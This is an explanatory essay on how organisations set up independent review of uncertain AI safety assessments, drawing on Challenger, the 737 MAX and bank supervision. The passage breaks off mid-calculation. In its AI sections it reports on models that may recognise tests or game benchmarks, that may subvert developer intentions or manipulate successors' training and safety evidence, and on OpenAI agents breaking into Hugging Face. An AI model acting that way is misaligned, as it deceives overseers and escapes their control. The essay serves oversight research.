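# How organisations set up independent review of high-uncertainty safety assessments

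## What independent review means and what it is for

A safety assessment is a document that argues, from evidence, how much risk a system poses and whether that risk is acceptable. In an independent review, people who do not answer to the document's authors check that argument. Ordinary companies have long had internal auditors to check how they manage risk. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) dates the discipline to the 1930s. Frontier AI companies, which build the most capable AI models, are newer to internal auditing.

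In a typical case, a team at an AI company must say whether a new model is safe enough for the company's own engineers to use. The model scores so high on some tests that they no longer separate a dangerous model from a harmless one. It behaves well on others, but it may have noticed that it was being tested. The team could defend either "the risk is low" or "we do not know", but only the first answer would let the company meet the release date that the team's manager has promised.

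In February 2026, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published a risk report that relied on evidence of this sort. The report argued that catastrophe was very unlikely to come from Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, automating research and development. Much of the argument depended on the claim that Opus 4.6 could not easily do the job of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. The model had already saturated most of the relevant tests, so Anthropic based the claim mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that studies whether the developers of advanced AI agents are on track to lose control of them. In its original review, METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. This finding was about the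 argument, and the conclusion might still have been true. The assessing team, the people who produce the assessment, are badly placed to notice such a gap between evidence and conclusion in their own work.

### Risk reports, safety cases and uncertainty

AI safety assessments come in two common forms. A risk report describes the dangers a company sees in its current models and explains why the company thinks they are tolerable. A safety case is more tightly structured. It states a specific claim, such as that a model cannot meaningfully help anyone build a biological weapon, and sets out the evidence, the assumptions and the conditions under which the claim holds.

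A plan by Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, scheming and sabotage, shows what such a structure looks like. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the four claims that Apollo will examine at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT:

1. Training did not give the models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions.
2. Strong tests do not bring subversion out.
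3. The models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. Reasoning behind subversion would be detectable.

The fourth claim props up the second and third. A record with no attempts in it means little unless an attempt would have shown.

An assessment is highly uncertain when its conclusion rests largely on judgement, indirect evidence or untested assumptions. The staff survey, for example, is indirect evidence because it records what 16 people believed the model could do. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful system might try to undermine human control, and that a good score on an alignment benchmark may only show that training taught the model to game it.

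Better access reduces this uncertainty but doesn't always remove it. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic shared a private version of its August 2026 report and a large amount of other non-public data. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low. Even with this access, it concluded only that those models had plausibly crossed their early-warning threshold, a level of capability that a company sets in advance as a signal for stronger precautions.

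### Why two reviewers can miss the same flaw

A second reader helps only to the extent that the second reader makes different mistakes. Suppose two reviewers each miss a serious flaw with probability p. Let ρ (rho) be the correlation between their misses: 0 if one reviewer's miss tells you nothing about the other's, 1 if they always miss the same flaws. The probability that both miss it is

p² + ρp(1 − p)

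The first term is the ordinary product for two unrelated events. The second is the covariance, the extra overlap that comes from whatever the reviewers share. With p = 0.2 the formula gives these results:

| Correlation of misses (ρ) | Both miss the flaw | Second misses it, given that the first did |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 20% |
| 0.25 | 8% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 60% |
| 1 | 20% | 100% |

If each reviewer misses 20% of serious flaws, adding a second reviewer whose errors are independent of the first's cuts the share that goes unnoticed from 20% to 4%. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the share falls only to 12%, which is half the reduction.

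The same arithmetic can help an organisation decide how much expertise to give up for independence. An outsider who knows the system less well might miss 40% of serious flaws. If those misses are independent of the team's, the joint miss rate is 0.2 × 0.4, or 8%, compared with 12% for the expert colleague. The outsider would have to miss 60% for the two joint rates to be equal. These figures are illustrative, since an organisation rarely knows its reviewers' ρ. The formula also assumes that someone acts on a flaw once any reviewer sees it.

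Several things raise ρ. Reviewers who rely on the same test results share any measurement errors in them, and reviewers with the same training tend to leave the same assumptions unexamined. People who work together can come to treat a warning sign as normal because nothing bad has yet followed it, which is called normalisation of deviance. Reviewers who report to the same manager, with a release date to meet, also share a reason to hope for a favourable result.

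### Kinds of independence

"Independent" can refer to a reviewer's reporting line, finances, career, access to information, method or freedom to publish. A reviewer can be independent in some of these ways but not others, so readers learn little from the word alone.

Review is structurally independent when the reviewer's reporting line, pay and career do not depend on the assessing team or on those who want the project to go ahead. An internal audit department, as Gomez and colleagues describe it, has an independent reporting line because it answers directly to the board, but the company still pays its staff. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) requires outside evaluators to hold no equity in the company they evaluate and not to depend on it financially or operationally.

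Outside reviewers are funded in different ways. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, though some decline, and it promises in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that payment never depends on the results. This removes the most direct financial pressure, but a reviewer may still want the next contract. METR accepts no funding from AI companies and no donations from employees of frontier AI companies, but it uses a significant amount of free model access from the companies.

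Careers and friendships are harder to keep apart, particularly in a small field. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, partly because METR itself discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to recuse itself under the rules for accountants doing audits. Disclosure lets readers discount a verdict, but it does not remove blind spots that friends share. The February case is evidence against Gyges's view, because METR published an unfavourable finding that a captive reviewer would have had reason to soften.

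Reviewers' access to information is separate from their freedom to publish. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but redacted nothing. METR saw much more when it studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, but Anthropic removed confidential information from the resulting report. Writing to a House of Commons committee on Anthropic's behalf, White (2026) conceded in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

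The concession matters because review has a second purpose besides catching errors. A company holds evidence that it cannot publish because it is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors. Anthropic wants evaluators to examine that evidence and publish reasoned conclusions, so that the public can hold the company to account for decisions it cannot fully explain. The company's right to redact information from the published review limits this accountability. If the redactions are heavy, readers have to trust the evaluator instead of the company. Cotra therefore wants evaluators to publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that outsiders can tell whether an evaluator was thorough or lenient.

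Independence of method means that the reviewer chooses the tests. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) quotes a post by three Google DeepMind staff about a pilot there in which "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". A developer that has never seen a test cannot tune a model to pass it, even by accident.

### Checking the argument and testing the system

Reviewers can check the developer's reasoning or gather their own evidence. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of frontier AI companies, calls the first job confirmation and the second a robustness assessment. To confirm a developer's assessment, reviewers can re-run key tests (replication), check whether the tests measure what the developer thinks they measure (methodology review), or follow the reasoning from results to conclusion, looking for weak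 inferences and unstated assumptions (holistic review). In a robustness assessment, reviewers use their own methods, including attempts to break the model's safeguards as an attacker would.

These catch different faults. A methodology review can show that a quiz on pathogens measures general microbiology and is weak evidence of the ability to make a weapon, but it cannot find a bug in the software that ran the quiz. Fresh tests might reveal the effects of that bug but still miss a bad inference from good data. A reviewer who reads only the developer's results has a ρ close to 1 for any error in the measurements, no matter how independent the reviewer's employer is of the developer.

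Outside reviewers cannot always run new tests themselves. When OpenAI prepared to release gpt-oss, a pair of models whose weights anyone can download and modify, it wanted to know whether a malicious user could retrain them to pose a serious biological or cyber threat. OpenAI did the retraining and measurements itself, at large scale. According to OpenAI, few organisations outside the major AI companies have the infrastructure to repeat such work, so it asked outside assessors to review its methods and results instead. The assessors made recommendations over several weeks. OpenAI improved its procedure in response to some of them and published its reasons for rejecting others.

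There is disagreement about how much confirmation is worth at present. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that targeted confirmation may be enough for models far from a dangerous level of capability, with fresh testing added as they come close. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, thinks that talk of verifying and auditing is premature because companies' claims about loss of control are too high-level and imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove. She thinks outside investigators would do more good by producing new evidence, as scientists do. The February review only partly supports her view. METR was able to identify a gap between evidence and conclusion in an existing document, which was worth knowing before anyone relied on the document. But closing the gap would have required better evidence about what the model could do, which METR could not get by rereading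 the document.

A reviewer may also decline to give a verdict. Apollo Research examined a version of the same model, Claude Opus 4.6, for alignment risks but declined to give a formal assessment of it.

### Two meanings of "embedded"

People in the field use "embedded" for two nearly opposite arrangements. One is an in-team reviewer, who belongs to the assessing or development team or answers to its managers. The other is an embedded outside evaluator, who is employed by another organisation but works inside the company, with access close to an employee's.

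The second arrangement is recent. In October 2026 Anthropic announced employee-like access for a team from METR. The team has six people, with company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). The following month OpenAI began pilots with four organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce (OpenAI, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*).

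The argument for bringing outside testers into a company is largely about timing. Until recently, they often received a model shortly before its public release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that tests at that stage could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's agents broke into a platform for sharing AI models, because the trouble arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on procedures that a tester with access only to the model cannot see, such as whether the company's monitoring covers every place the model runs. Apollo has an interest in this argument because it has taken steps to become an embedded evaluator itself, but its point about timing still holds.

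Embedded reviewers do not necessarily have the same access as employees. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce's access is not comparable to "employee-level" access. Its staff will see a handful of models and selected internal evaluations, and OpenAI will decide on any request for more. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers said the programme falls far short of what OpenAI had promised.

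Reviewers employed outside the developer can still do work that mainly serves it. Goodfire, which analyses the internal workings of models, will write mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use the findings to make safety improvements. Mowshowitz says this looks a lot like contract work. It may be valuable, but it is closer to what an in-team reviewer does.

In-team reviewers usually know the system better than any outside reviewer could. They have watched the tests run, know which results surprised people, and can get questions answered the same day. They have full access to information but very little of the other kinds of independence. The manager who wants the release also decides their next promotion, and they would check the team's work using tests the team built.

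## How reviewers inside a team come to accept warning signs

Reviewers inside a team know the system well, which makes them useful but can also make its faults look ordinary to them. The sociologist Diane Vaughan named this "normalisation of deviance", drawing on evidence from the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off in 1986, killing all seven astronauts.

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), Vaughan reconstructed years of decisions about the part that failed. She concluded that the managers and engineers had made a disastrous mistake in small steps, each of which had seemed reasonable to them at the time. The usual explanation had been that managers at NASA, the US space agency, knowingly risked the crew's lives to keep to a schedule.

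### How NASA came to accept damaged seals

The shuttle's two booster rockets came in segments. At each joint between segments, two rubber O-rings kept hot gas from escaping, the second as a backup for the first. People worried about the joint before any shuttle flew. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that the contractor, Morton Thiokol, did not accept what early tests implied about the design, and that NASA did not accept its own engineers' judgement that the design was unacceptable.

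In Vaughan's account, NASA then went through the same cycle again and again:

1. A test or flight produced a sign of danger, such as a scorched O-ring.
2. Officials formally acknowledged the problem.
3. Engineers reviewed the evidence, worked out what had gone wrong and often changed something.
4. Officials formally accepted the risk that remained.
5. The shuttle flew again.

When the shuttle came back safely, the damage that officials had accepted in step 4 became the standard for the next round. Engineers compared new damage with that standard instead of the original requirement, which was that the rings should not erode at all. Each comparison showed only a small change, but over several years these added up to a large change that nobody at NASA ever decided to make.

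Engineers first found O-ring erosion after the shuttle's second flight, in November 1981. In January 1985, on the coldest launch until then, hot gas blew past a primary O-ring. That April, heat also eroded a backup ring. NASA tried to fix the problem. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* describes engineers adding heat-resistant putty as an extra seal. The shuttle kept returning, so the fixes seemed to work, and NASA came to see the O-rings as an acceptable risk. Vaughan told Astronomy magazine that this went on "until accepting the failure was normal and routine for them".

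The engineering analysis helped make the damage acceptable. After the January 1985 flight, engineers measured erosion about a third of a ring's radius deep. A test had suggested that a ring would fail only if erosion reached a full radius, so NASA credited the seal with a safety factor of three. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, objected that this misused the term, because a safety factor is the spare strength of a part that is working as designed. A ring that erodes when it was designed not to is already failing, and nobody could say how deep the next erosion would go.

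### The night before the launch

On 27 January 1986, Thiokol's engineers held a teleconference with NASA managers. The forecast was for temperatures below freezing, and the engineers feared that cold rubber would not seal the joints. Thiokol at first advised in writing against launching below 53°F, the temperature of the coldest previous launch. NASA's managers challenged the advice and Thiokol's managers withdrew it, although their engineers still objected. NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center was responsible for the boosters. *Power to Explore*, a history of the centre, records that Thiokol executives and Marshall project managers both rejected calls for a delay.

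*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) describes how the burden of proof had reversed by then. Engineers had once needed to establish that the shuttle was safe before it could fly, but now those who urged caution had to prove that it was unsafe. The Thiokol engineers could not prove this with the data they had.

A team that studies only its anomalies can easily miss the conditions that produce them. The Challenger engineers might have made a stronger case with a graph that included every flight. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident later made two plots of O-ring damage against temperature, one with only the damaged flights and one with every flight. The first shows no obvious pattern. In the second, all four launches at 63°F or below had damage, compared with three of the twenty at 66°F or above.

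The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident also found that the officials who made the final decision did not know about Thiokol's original advice against launching or its engineers' continuing opposition. The commission thought it highly unlikely that they would have launched if they had known all the facts. NASA had safety staff who might have passed the warning on, but nobody had thought to invite them to the teleconference. The commission was surprised that, after many hours of testimony, no witness had mentioned them.

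### Why nobody needs to act in bad faith

The commission and Vaughan largely agree about what happened but judge it differently. The commission criticised NASA for minimising the worsening joint problems in briefings to management. Vaughan first considered misconduct, then noticed that decisions that looked scandalous to outsiders had been normal inside NASA. Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* quotes her finding that "no one was playing 'Russian roulette'", because analysis of the damage and the success of later missions had convinced both engineers and managers that it was safe to fly.

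If Vaughan is right, an organisation can't protect itself simply by hiring honest reviewers. A reviewer who has sat through every round of the cycle will sincerely report that the latest damage is within experience. A second reviewer with the same history will probably agree, and their misses will be highly correlated (a high ρ in the earlier formula). A reviewer who compared the damage with the original requirement would be more likely to object. That reviewer could be an outsider, or an insider whose job is to make that comparison each time.

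### Boeing employees who certified the 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets aircraft makers do some of the work of certifying their own aircraft. At Boeing, authorised representatives do part of this work. AirInsight describes them as employees with special permission to check, on the FAA's behalf, that designs meet its requirements. They are responsible to the regulator for their findings but work for the company that wants the aircraft approved.

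This system was in place when Boeing developed the 737 MAX, two of which crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to faulty sensor data. As Barkett and colleagues recount, MCAS began as a minor system for rare situations. During development, Boeing gave it more authority over the aircraft and let it rely on a single sensor, so that one fault could trigger it. Each change was judged acceptable, much as with the O-rings.

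Some people inside Boeing saw the danger. In 2016 an authorised representative raised concerns within the company, including about MCAS activating repeatedly. According to Business Jet Traveler, the representative did not pass these concerns to the FAA, and they did not lead to adequate design changes. A Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to diagnose and respond to an MCAS activation in a simulator and described the condition as "catastrophic". Federal guidelines assume that pilots will respond within four seconds, according to Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle*.

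Stronger review at the FAA might have made up for this. But the House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* (2020) blamed "grossly insufficient oversight" and regulatory capture, an overly close relationship between a regulator and the companies it regulates. FAA managers also overruled their own technical experts "at the behest of Boeing", according to Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX* (2020). The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report, and the FAA disputed its broader conclusion. AirlineGeeks' *U.S. House Condemns Boeing, FAA in 737 MAX Disasters* quotes the agency as saying that its certification processes "have consistently produced safe aircraft designs". That record is relevant, but NASA relied on the same kind of evidence.

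The 737 MAX fits Vaughan's theory less well than Challenger does. The committee accused Boeing of concealing information, and Good Morning America quotes the committee's finding that Boeing played down the fact that MCAS was a new system "in order to avoid greater FAA scrutiny". If the committee was right about the motive, Boeing made a calculated decision. A reviewer who has stopped seeing a problem needs a fresh comparison with the requirement, but one who sees it and tells only the employer needs a protected route to the regulator. More knowledge of aircraft would not have helped the second kind of reviewer.

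### Bank examiners stationed inside banks

The Federal Reserve Bank of New York supervises some of the largest American banks, and its examiners work inside them. They are formally more independent than Boeing's representatives, because the Fed employs them. Their position resembles that of an outside evaluator embedded at an AI company.

After the 2008 financial crisis, the New York Fed's president, William Dudley, asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to find out why its supervisors had missed the danger. Beim worked with eight senior officials, had unrestricted access to staff and wrote a confidential report in 2009. He found that examiners feared contradicting their superiors and that the Fed as a whole deferred too much to the banks. One supervisor told him, "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in." According to the investigative newsroom ProPublica,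 senior Fed officers asked Beim to remove the remark, and he refused.

Beim (2014), in *Testimony of David O. Beim*, told a Senate subcommittee that he had found a great deal of what he called the weak form of capture, in which a regulator has rules that companies dislike but enforces them timidly. He had found no evidence that the Fed put banks' interests ahead of the public's. He gave two main causes for the timidity. The first is that examiners want to get on with their bosses, and many hope that a bank will one day offer them a better-paid job. The second is that they depend on banks to explain what the banks are doing.

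Beim had seen the second cause as a banker. In about 1980 he ran a department at Bankers Trust that was building a business in swaps, then a new kind of financial contract. When a team from the New York Fed came to ask how swaps worked, he spent several hours explaining, but their understanding was still elementary compared with that of the bankers who traded swaps full time. The Fed could demand any data it liked, but it depended on bankers choosing to explain what the data meant. Beim thought they would do so only in a collaborative relationship, so an examiner who confronted a bank risked losing their help. An AI evaluator who relies on a company's staff to interpret unfamiliar results is in much the same position.

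The Fed tried to act on Beim's advice by hiring expert examiners who were willing to speak up. One was Carmen Segarra, a lawyer with more than 13 years' experience in compliance. The Fed placed her at Goldman Sachs in late 2011 and fired her after seven months. She had secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings, which ProPublica and the radio programme *This American Life* made public in 2014.

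The recordings show how a team can soften a finding without disproving it. Segarra had to determine whether Goldman had a firm-wide policy on conflicts of interest. After at least 15 meetings on the subject, she concluded that it did not, and her fellow specialists from other banks agreed that Goldman's policies fell short. Then a colleague pointed out a section on conflicts in the code of conduct on Goldman's website. Michael Silva, who led the Fed's team at the bank, pressed Segarra for about 40 minutes to drop her conclusion. He suggested that Goldman had "basic pieces of a policy" and needed to improve them dramatically. She offered to go through the evidence with anyone and said her superiors could overrule her after she had submitted the finding. She would not change it herself, and Silva fired her a week later.

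Her manager, Johnathon Kim, had earlier told her that he was criticising how she came across to colleagues, not her knowledge or her assessments. He advised her to use "definitely" only for a "consensus view of definitely". ProPublica pairs this with an earlier warning in Beim's report that consensus-building leads to "a whittling down of issues".

The case leaves unclear who was right. The New York Fed said it fired Segarra only for her performance, and a judge dismissed her lawsuit without ruling on its merits. Goldman said her claim about its policies was plainly wrong. Two compliance experts who reviewed Goldman's code of conduct for ProPublica disagreed, saying the code did not amount to the firm-wide policy that Fed guidance describes. Some of Segarra's colleagues found her abrasive, and the recordings partly support that complaint.

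The recordings do show how the Fed's team reacted to disagreement. After a meeting about a Goldman deal that Silva privately called "legal but shady", an examiner worried that tough questions might discourage the bank from disclosing such deals in future, even though the law obliges banks to answer the Fed's questions. When Segarra suggested checking whether Goldman had followed guidance on money laundering, the group ignored her. ProPublica's *Secret Tapes Hint at Turmoil in New York Fed Team Monitoring JPMorgan* describes trouble at that bank too, where examiners complained that their own side was blocking their work and some asked for transfers.

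Segarra was independent of Goldman, but she had to answer to Silva, the Fed official who managed the day-to-day relationship with the bank, as well as to her own specialist bosses. The New York Fed typically tries to move examiners every few years to keep them from growing too close to a bank, but rotation does little when a manager wants the relationship to go smoothly.

### Near misses in experiments

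These cases come from investigations of disasters and disputes, so they cannot show how people in ordinary jobs react to a near miss. Dillon and Tinsley (2008) tested this directly in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, defining a near miss as an event in which chance helped to avert a failure.

In one study, students and NASA staff and contractors judged a project manager who had supervised the launch of an unmanned spacecraft and skipped some precautions for lack of time. Participants read one of three endings, in which the mission succeeded, ran into trouble but survived by luck, or failed. The manager made the same choices each time, but participants judged the outcome rather than the decisions they needed to learn from. They rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one, and both much higher than the one whose mission failed.

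The second set of studies tested how near misses affect people's later decisions. Participants ran the daily operations of a simulated Mars rover and had estimates of how likely its wheels were to be damaged. Dillon and Tinsley gave two groups the same failure data, but only one group also read about earlier near misses. That group made riskier choices. Reading about the near misses had lowered their sense of danger but not their estimate of the probability of failure.

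Feeling a little safer after a success isn't always irrational. A run of safe flights is some evidence that flying is safe, but often very little. Challenger's last launch was the shuttle programme's 25th. Feynman found that NASA's working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, and its managers at 1 in 100,000. On the engineers' figure, the probability of 24 safe flights in a row is

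0.99²⁴ ≈ 0.79

On the managers' figure, the probability of a clean record is almost 1. The clean record was therefore only about 1.27 times as likely under their figure as under the other estimate. Someone who initially gave the two estimates equal odds should have become only about 56% confident in the managers' figure. This calculation leaves out the damaged O-rings, which were evidence against the managers.

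The effect also depends on how people describe a near miss. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) examines decisions about hurricanes and deep-water oil drilling, among other hazards. People took fewer precautions after a near miss if they saw it as a disaster that did not happen, and more if they saw it as a disaster that almost happened. Readers of a safety assessment are likely to respond differently to "the safeguard held" than to "one of two safeguards failed", even though both may describe the same event.

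Leaders can make a difference too. BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* reports that a later study, led by Dillon and co-authored by NASA's Edward Rogers, found that NASA was better at recording near misses when its leaders stressed safety. The study covered only one agency, so other changes that happened at the same time could explain the result.

### Does this happen in AI companies?

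Barkett and colleagues argued in September 2026 that frontier AI companies are prone to the same drift. They took four mechanisms from earlier research on organisations and illustrated them with Challenger, the 737 MAX and the 1979 partial meltdown of a nuclear reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania.

| Mechanism | Historical example | Suggested counterpart in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Production pressure: safety work becomes an obstacle to a schedule | Repeated delays to Challenger's launch | Companies race each other, and an evaluation may delay a release |
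| False assurance from prior success: no disaster yet counts as evidence of safety | Each uneventful shuttle flight made the next approval easier | A model passes its tests and causes no known harm, so the company trusts both the model and the tests |
| Structural secrecy: the division of labour keeps information from the people who need it | Operators at Three Mile Island handled anomalies informally and did not report them | Safety researchers' concerns may not reach the people who decide on a release |
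| Erosion of independent oversight: reviewers and reviewed grow too close | Boeing staff certified Boeing's aircraft for the FAA | Companies write, apply and enforce their own safety policies |

Barkett and colleagues mainly argue that a company can complete every step of its safety process and still drift into accepting warning signs, because the drift happens inside the process. NASA, for example, drifted while holding its reviews and signing its forms. If this is right, another checklist would do little good. They recommend separating the people who can stop a release from those under pressure to ship, and requiring fresh evidence of safety for each new generation of models. They want earlier deployments to count as "precedent rather than proof".

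The mapping is plausible, but there is little evidence that AI companies are drifting, as Barkett and colleagues acknowledge. They point to safety researchers who resigned and to companies that revised their safety policies, but companies that were learning from experience would also revise their policies. AI companies also know more about these dangers than NASA or Boeing did at a comparable stage. The fourth mechanism is no longer as clear-cut as the paper suggests. METR had already published its critical review of Anthropic's February report, and within two months of the paper both Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed to let outside evaluators work inside the company. The New York Fed's experience gives reason to doubt how independent these evaluators will be in practice.

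Barkett and colleagues propose that researchers collect successive versions of companies' safety policies and compare the changes with events at the time. Revisions should follow new safety information if companies are learning, but loosen the rules and follow competitors' moves if deviance is becoming normal. These explanations are often hard to separate, because a rival's powerful new model is a competitive threat and also brings new information about what such models can do. The clearest evidence that deviance is becoming normal would be a rule that a company loosened soon after a rival's release, without giving a safety reason that was unavailable before.

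### The hindsight objection

All three historical cases ended in disaster. Barkett and colleagues chose them because investigators had documented them thoroughly, and accept that the cases show how the mechanisms work, "not how often they end in failure". This is a serious limit because production pressure and awkward communication between departments exist in most large organisations, including many that never have a disaster.

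Suppose that 800 of 1,000 risky projects show all four mechanisms, and that 20 of those 800 end in disaster while none of the other 200 do. Someone who investigates only the disasters will find the mechanisms every time. But a manager who spots them in a project should put the chance of disaster at 20 in 800, or 2.5%, compared with 2% for a project picked at random, so the mechanisms are almost useless as a warning. Removing them might still be worthwhile, because it would prevent all 20 disasters if the mechanisms cause them.

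As evidence that the problem is general, the paper cites a review of 33 studies that found normalisation of deviance in oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, healthcare and rail. But if it is that common, and most flights and operations end safely, finding it in AI companies is weak evidence that any of them is close to a catastrophe.

In a later chapter, *System Effects*, Vaughan points out that the shuttle was an experimental vehicle, with anomalies on many parts on every mission. So neither the O-ring erosion nor the foam debris that later led to the loss of the shuttle Columbia stood out at the time as the danger signal it seemed afterwards. NASA could not have grounded the fleet for every anomaly and still had a space programme. Barkett and colleagues write that at Three Mile Island, too, treating every anomaly as a potential crisis was "organizationally unsustainable".

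Peter Sandman, a consultant on risk communication, says near misses are hard to tell from false alarms even after an accident. He thinks safety professionals are prone to the gambler's fallacy of believing that a series of near misses means an accident is "overdue". Most other people make the opposite mistake and find near misses more reassuring than alarming. In an article for AIHA, an association of workplace health and safety professionals, he calls the research on this "unequivocal".

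Reviewers can't be expected to pick out the one fatal anomaly in advance, as the objection says, but they can check why the team tolerates each anomaly. The team may understand the cause and be able to show that the effect has a limit, or its main reason may be that nothing bad has happened yet. The O-ring erosion belonged in the second group because nobody could predict how deep it would go, and a reviewer could have established that in 1985. This check would have shortened the list of anomalies on which NASA needed to spend its limited time, though it would not have shown that Challenger would fail.

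### Signs that a manager can look for

A manager usually can't tell from a single safety assessment whether standards have slipped, because the latest version looks reasonable beside the one before it. Most of the useful signs appear only when someone compares documents over time.

One warning sign is a threshold that the team redefines after a model reaches it. The change can be legitimate, since early thresholds are often guesses and a test may turn out to measure the wrong thing. It is harder to judge when people disagree about whether the model has reached the threshold, as with the early-warning threshold in Anthropic's August 2026 report. The manager can ask whether someone who did not know the test result would have accepted the argument for the new threshold. It helps if the team wrote down, before testing, what the threshold was for and what would justify moving it.

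A related sign is an assessment that compares a problem only with what the company accepted last time. Reviewers may judge each model "no worse than the previous model" even as the series gets steadily worse. The remedy is to keep the original requirement in the document and show the whole series beside it, including the cases where nothing went wrong.

Reviewers who hear "no incident so far" should ask how likely a clean record would be if the system were dangerous. For the shuttle, the engineers' estimate of the risk implied a 79% chance of a clean record. For an AI model that might hide its misbehaviour, the chance also depends on whether the company's monitoring would have caught an incident. If the team can't estimate either, the clean record should count for little in the assessment.

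Objections that weaken from one draft to the next are easier to find if someone keeps the drafts. Tom Geraghty, in *Normalisation of Deviance (Challenger)*, gives an example from NASA, where "a no-go below 53°F" became "lower temperatures are in the direction of badness". A manager can work out what to do at 40°F from the first wording but not from the second. Silva's proposed change from no policy to "basic pieces of a policy" would have had a similar effect. Some objections should weaken because the reviewer learns something or the team fixes the problem, but then somebody should be able to point to the new evidence. If all that changed was the number of people in the meeting who disagreed, the manager should restore the original wording and ask the person who wrote it about the change.

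Managers can also listen to how colleagues talk about a reviewer who objects. Complaints about the reviewer's tone may be fair, as some of those about Segarra seem to have been, but they don't show that the finding is wrong. It is a bad sign when people respond to the complaints but not to the finding, or when a worry comes up at meeting after meeting and never leads to a decision. Beim heard about many such meetings at the New York Fed before the financial crisis. Officials gave long presentations on the risks building up in the banking system, but no meeting ended with a proposal for what to do about them.

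## Choosing which assessments need independent review

AI companies make far more safety judgements than outsiders can check. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company publishes a risk report every three to six months, plus a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than any it has already analysed. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) has more than 60 pages on misalignment alone, the danger that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Between reports, staff make many smaller decisions, such as letting a model work unattended or connecting it to another internal system, and each depends on someone's judgement of the risk.

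Reviewers are scarce and short of time, so a company that spread them evenly would give every assessment only a shallow review. It therefore needs a way to decide which assessments should get a thorough one. Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that there are "no well-established organizations or procedures for this sort of practice". METR (2026) had ten business days to test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, and relied mainly on information that Anthropic supplied.

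### Severity, uncertainty and reversibility

Severity is how bad the harm would be if the assessment were wrong. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet Californian and European law, covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. A mistake about whether a chatbot gives poor gardening advice would do far less harm, so a reviewer on the same team can check that assessment.

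Uncertainty depends on how much direct evidence the team has. A team assessing a new kind of agent has to guess much more than one assessing a small update to a model that customers have used for a year, because the second team can draw on a year of records.

Reversibility is whether the company could undo the decision after finding the mistake. It can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but it can't recall weights that people have already downloaded. Internal use can be hard to reverse too, because switching off a model would not repair any later models whose training it had manipulated. Anthropic warns in its policy that models used widely inside AI companies could manipulate the training of their successors and the evidence about their own safety.

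A sensible rule is to send an assessment to structurally independent reviewers when the possible harm is severe and either the evidence is weak or the decision is hard to undo. The company can send them a random sample of the remaining assessments, which also shows whether it is choosing the right ones for review.

The weakness of any such rule is that the assessing team usually supplies the estimates. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was not monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face because it had underestimated the model's capabilities. Anyone using the same estimate to choose assessments for review would probably have passed over that model too. OpenAI now requires a new kind of monitoring for all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on models at or above a set capability level. A fixed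 cut-off leaves less room for optimism about individual cases, but somebody still has to judge how capable the model is.

### What a flawed argument adds to the risk

Suppose a safety assessment puts the risk of catastrophe at 1 in 10,000. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that this is the risk only if the assessment's argument is sound. A reader who wants the actual risk must also allow for the possibility that it isn't:

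P(harm) = P(harm | sound) × P(sound) + P(harm | unsound) × P(unsound)

The vertical bar means "given that". If there is a 5% chance that the argument is unsound, and a 1% risk of catastrophe if it is, the total is

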